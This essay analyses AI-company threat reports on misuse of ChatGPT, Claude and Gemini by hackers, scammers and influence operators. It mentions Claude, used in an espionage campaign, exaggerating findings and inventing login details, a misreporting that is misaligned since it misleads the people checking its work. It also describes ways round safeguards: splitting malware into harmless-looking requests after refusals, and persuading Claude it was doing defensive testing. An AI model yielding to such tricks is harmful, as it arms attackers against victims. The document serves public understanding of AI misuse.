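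The developer of "ScopeCreep", the June malware, used a new account for each small improvement. The malware was hidden in a copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that displays an aiming mark in video games, and distributed through a public code repository. It was designed to steal passwords and login data from players' browsers and notify the developer of each new victim. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT to add features, and also used it to debug his code and set up the server that controlled the malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, so the malware had probably reached real users. OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely before the hosting company removed the repository.

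Also in June, OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two groups that researchers have publicly attributed to China. Some of the users looked up US Special Operations Command, satellite communications and the US government's classified networks. Others asked for help with ordinary system administration, scanning servers or a program for guessing passwords. One was writing software to make a set of Android phones post and like things on social media.

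Another user in this cluster researched how ChatGPT or DeepSeek might automate penetration testing (probing a computer system for weaknesses). These users had professional knowledge and a range of projects, whereas the people behind "VAGue Focus" had asked only elementary questions about hacking tools. OpenAI had an unusually broad view of these users' work but did not identify anyone they had successfully attacked.

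### Harmless pieces of code

The Russian-speaking developer in the October report wanted programs for controlling other people's computers and stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. When ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, he asked for components instead.

A thief can ask ChatGPT separately for components that look harmless, such as code that reads saved passwords and code that uploads a file, and then combine them on his own computer. OpenAI sees only the separate requests, because he never asks ChatGPT for the finished program.

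OpenAI wrote that the developer "likely" assembled the pieces. His choice of components and his habit of returning to the same code suggest that he did. OpenAI also saw the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. The developer needed considerable expertise to use the model's output. Many of his prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, though he also asked for help with simple tasks such as generating passwords in bulk.

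The Korean-language operators divided their work by account, using one for browser extensions, for example, and another for VPNs. Many of the accounts were also active during the same short periods, which suggests a team with assigned tasks. The operators also drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, that imitated government offices or financial companies. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in the campaign that Trellix described. The overlap with Trellix's findings is therefore better evidence of who the users may have been than of what ChatGPT contributed to the attacks.

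### The Chinese phishing campaign

The Chinese-language cluster in the October report offers the best chance to compare OpenAI's account with outside evidence. It overlapped with hackers named by two security firms, Volexity (which calls them UTA0388) and Proofpoint (UNK_DROPPITCH). According to OpenAI, their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

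The users had ChatGPT write short, polite emails from invented academics, conference organisers or business contacts. They asked for changes of tone, regional vocabulary and references to particular institutions, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's communications, but then used one simple key that never changed. Some of their code resembled GOVERSHELL, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker remote access) that Volexity had found in the group's attacks.

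Volexity had seen the emails that targets received, and many made little sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that some combined English, Mandarin and German. Archives containing the malware also held pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. The group sent as many as 26 phishing emails in three days. Volexity concluded that the clues together strongly supported the use of a language model, though no single clue proved it.

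The Hacker News (2025) reports that Volexity had "medium confidence" that automation, "LLM or otherwise", had written and sent some emails with little or no human oversight.

This seems at odds with the careful editing that OpenAI saw. The hackers may have polished some emails in ChatGPT and produced others with a different system. They had looked into using DeepSeek to collect targets from web pages and write messages likely to interest each one, though OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. Alternatively, they may have polished templates by hand and then let a program send them to the wrong people, for example by sending a German email to someone who reads Chinese.

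OpenAI examined prompts and Volexity examined delivered emails, which makes their agreement on AI use fairly convincing. Their work was not fully independent, though, because OpenAI's report already referred to Volexity's research.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* covers an earlier period and does not mention AI. In April and May 2025, Proofpoint saw the group approach investment analysts who specialised in Taiwanese semiconductors, posing as a fictitious investment firm that wanted to collaborate. The malware included HealthKick, which Volexity considers the predecessor of GOVERSHELL. This supports OpenAI's account of the targets and malware, but not its claims about ChatGPT.

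In the spring, Proofpoint also saw the operators use the malware to explore targets' systems and install a remote management tool if a target looked interesting. Their commands contained typing mistakes, so Proofpoint thought people were entering them by hand. The malware was clumsy and sometimes treated the server's routine messages as commands. Volexity, which studied the campaigns from June to August, did not have enough data to say whether language models had made the group more successful. But it expected so many tailored emails, even with some in the wrong language, to give the hackers a significant number of chances to get in.

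## Whether ChatGPT gave these actors new abilities

OpenAI's main conclusion is that operators fitted AI into the way they already worked, gained speed, translation and fluent writing but no novel capability, and exposed themselves to detection by using ChatGPT. By "no novel capability", OpenAI means that they could have done the same things with other publicly available resources. The cases provide good evidence that operators kept their working methods, but weaker evidence that they gained no new capability, because that depends on what the same people could have done without the model.

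### Old methods, faster work

OpenAI's investigators held this view before the 2025 cases. In May 2024, Nimmo was quoted as saying that influence operators were mixing AI with human work, and that AI did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

Most of the 2025 cases fit the description of actors adding AI to existing workflows. Romance scams and paid newspaper articles are much older than chatbots, and in October OpenAI wrote that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. But sometimes the existing workflows were other people's. OpenAI later described the romance scammers in its February 2025 report as a newly established operation, so they had no earlier workflow of their own and were copying a well-known fraud.

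Some operators changed their methods more than others. "Date Bait", the fake dating agency in the February 2026 report, advertised to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where scammers demanded larger and larger payments. The scam followed the usual steps, but the chatbot replaced the person who would have answered the men first.

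OpenAI's evidence for the gains in speed and language comes mostly from what these actors asked ChatGPT to do. It wrote that the benefits to the Chinese phishing group were "likely fewer language errors, faster glue code, and quicker adjustments" (glue code connects existing programs). It published no figures for how long the same tasks took before the actors used ChatGPT. The clearest gain is in translation, which let scammers who wrote in Chinese hold conversations in Swahili and Kinyarwanda.

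Fluent text did not by itself attract a large audience. The February 2026 report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, who requested seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI. This is about as close as the reports come to an experiment, although the six texts were not identical.

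### What "no novel capability" means

OpenAI "found no evidence" that its models had given novel capabilities to the Russian-speaking malware developer or the Korean-language operators. For the Chinese phishing group, it also wrote that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". That is a stronger claim, and it is hard to justify because OpenAI could not see what the group did with the code outside ChatGPT.

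OpenAI's test compares ChatGPT with public resources, which some people may be unable to use. Instructions for decrypting saved passwords may be online, but someone who can't follow them can't steal passwords until a model writes the code. That person has gained an ability, though not a novel one in OpenAI's sense. The 2025 cases contain little evidence about such beginners because many of the hackers already had technical skills.

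The use of existing workflows also doesn't show that ChatGPT gave these actors no new abilities. A scam team with no Kinyarwanda speaker can keep its usual script, from the first text message to the fake fee, and use AI to defraud Kinyarwanda speakers for the first time. If this is not a novel capability, it is because other translation tools were already available, not because the script is familiar.

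A model can also increase harm without giving actors new abilities, by making their existing work cheaper. Suppose a hypothetical scam centre can afford 1,000 conversations a month and 1% of its targets lose money, for a total of 10 victims. If a model halves the cost of each conversation, the same budget pays for 2,000 conversations and, at the same success rate, produces 20 victims. This reasoning applies to any fraud in which each message has its own chance of success. It applies less well to propaganda, because a thousand extra posts from accounts that nobody follows may reach nobody.

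OpenAI's cases are limited evidence of what attackers can gain from AI. The groups that gain most may also be the best at hiding from OpenAI, so the reports may miss them. OpenAI also has no comparison with the same people working without AI. Finally, ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and attackers might have got more from a model without safeguards.

Still, the evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. OpenAI could read the requests, and most were for translation, editing, debugging or ordinary code. Some hackers still made elementary mistakes, such as never changing an encryption key. At least one operation apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help.

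### Working with other models

In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments, accusations of far-right sympathies, and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

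ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site for sharing artwork. None appeared to come from its models. The campaign attracted little attention, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

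The operators evidently didn't need ChatGPT, but they may still have needed AI. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the operators ran on their own computers.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that an operation had used its model, Claude, to decide when more than 100 social media accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts. OpenAI linked it to the actor behind "A2Z", an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. A2Z appears to be the operation that Nimmo said went quiet for about ten weeks after OpenAI's ban.

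Some operators use several models at once. The February 2026 report describes "No Bell", a Russian operation aimed at Africa, whose operators asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. Each company sees only part of such work, so it cannot tell from its own records how much AI helped overall.

### Whether AI gave the operators away

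The Takaichi campaign is good evidence that using ChatGPT can expose an operation. The campaign was run without ChatGPT, but OpenAI learned about it because a user who worked on it asked ChatGPT for help with status reports. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it matched some of the claims to public posts.

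The reports can't show how often this happens, because they cover only operators that OpenAI caught. OpenAI didn't always get its first clue from activity on ChatGPT. For example, it began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta. A group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company.

In 2026, OpenAI banned Chinese accounts for campaigning against American data centres. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, questioned whether China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing that debate. If he is right, OpenAI's cases overrepresent careless operators relative to capable ones.

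### What Google and Anthropic found

Google's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, reached nearly the same conclusion about Gemini. Government-backed hackers and influence operators had become more productive, but Google did not see them developing new capabilities. This supports OpenAI's conclusion but has the same limitation, since Google was studying accounts it had detected on a model with safeguards.

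By November 2025, Google had reported malware that queried a language model while running. One program, PROMPTSTEAL, used a Qwen model to write commands for collecting information and documents from an infected computer. Google reported that Russian military hackers had used it against Ukraine. Another, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus programs would be less likely to recognise it, but it was still experimental. PROMPTSTEAL was a new way to build malware, although its author could have written the commands in advance. OpenAI would not have seen PROMPTSTEAL, because it didn't use an OpenAI model.

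Anthropic's cases that year fit less well with the idea that AI only helped with existing work. In August, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run commands as well as write them, and the criminal used it to operate inside victims' networks. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and that ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude also helped decide which data to take and how much to demand.

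The second case was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group called GTG-1002. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, then had it search for weaknesses, break into systems and sort through stolen data, while people approved the main steps. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

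That percentage is the share of the work Claude did, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. The group relied mostly on standard, publicly available tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its results. By OpenAI's test, this might not count as a novel capability, since skilled hackers could have used the same tools without Claude. But one team could attack many organisations at once while a model did most of the work, and a test that leaves this out misses much of what had changed.

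The companies' products probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI wrote that its models "were not used to execute any threat actor tooling" in the case of the Russian-speaking developer. Anthropic could watch an attack through Claude Code as it happened. Google can combine what it sees on Gemini with its investigations of break-ins at other companies, which helps it find malware that uses a competitor's model.

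OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also report different things. OpenAI counts networks and rates the reach of influence operations. Anthropic gave the number of victims or targets in its two main hacking cases, but its November report did not include technical traces that other defenders could search for. Google names malware families, which other security firms can look for. None of them publishes a figure for how much more an attacker achieved with AI than without it.

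All these reports record what investigators saw attackers do, which may be less than the models could have done for them. The attackers in OpenAI's 2025 cases also used older models with safeguards, so those cases are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with a newer model.

### Influence operations in 2026

The more successful influence operations that OpenAI reported in 2026 relied on people and organisations that looked independent. In February, OpenAI placed two operations at the low end of Category 4. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and regional news outlets there appear to have published some of its articles. "No Bell" placed articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed.

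In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Jessica Brandt's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, says the operators used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. Brandt found that the institute's posts reached few people but regarded the AI-built institute as an advance. A Breakout Scale rating does not measure how easily someone can build a convincing source.

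OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October 2026, to a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark". The operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that these researchers seem to have produced most of the centre's original content. It also calls this and an Iranian case the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported, although OpenAI had already given Category 4 ratings to earlier operations.

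The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company supposedly warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching operation it had found,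 although it also found that the Russians had taken credit for events they had not caused.

AI-generated fakes made up a minority of this group's work. Much of its success came from impersonation, unwitting staff and an old dispute between Poles and Ukrainians. This fits OpenAI's view that such actors usually add AI to older methods. Linvill told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

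Linvill thought the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", had gained more from ChatGPT. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets and rated the operation Category 4. Linvill said AI had helped the operators write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

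OpenAI, by contrast, said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Both descriptions can be true. Inventing journalists is an old trick, but these operators may not have been able to do it well in English without ChatGPT. How much ChatGPT helped depends on whether they could have hired a good writer instead, and OpenAI has not published evidence on that. Not every article had to convince an editor, because one persona posted in a section of the US site Daily Kos where staff don't review posts before publication.

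### Objections to the reports

The disclosures are useful to people outside OpenAI. After the October 2026 report, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake Iranian authors on one British site, Middle East Monitor, which has since removed their author pages. Journalists could do this because OpenAI had described the personas, even though it had not named the outlets.

One objection is that the reports are also marketing, since OpenAI benefits if readers believe that its models give criminals little help and that its investigators catch them. The company also has a political interest. Its October 2025 report promoted "democratic AI", which it described as shaped by principles that America has always stood for, and cited OpenAI's own policy submission to the White House. A reader could easily conclude that authoritarian governments are the only ones that misuse AI.

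The best reply to criticism of OpenAI's political framing is that its influence cases are more varied than its slogan suggests. It has reported a Philippine marketing company working in support of a US-allied president, and its first influence report, in May 2024, included an Israeli operation. The framing also doesn't make the individual findings false. Readers can check public posts themselves. VIGINUM and other researchers did so, and their work led OpenAI to lower its rating of "Stop News".

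The conflict of interest was greater in June 2026, when OpenAI reported on two Chinese networks. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other attacked US technology policy and was linked to accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI needs data centres, and a month earlier Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that opposition to them was not "organic". A report about foreign propaganda could help discredit Americans who are genuinely worried about their bills. However, OpenAI wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns in a legitimate debate. It found no meaningful spread beyond the data-centre network's own activity and put the other network in Category 1.

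The objection about missing data is harder to answer, because OpenAI could publish the number of accounts it bans, or explain how it decides that a capability is not new, without revealing any conversations. It does have reasons to withhold some details, since full transcripts could expose victims or teach operators how to avoid detection.
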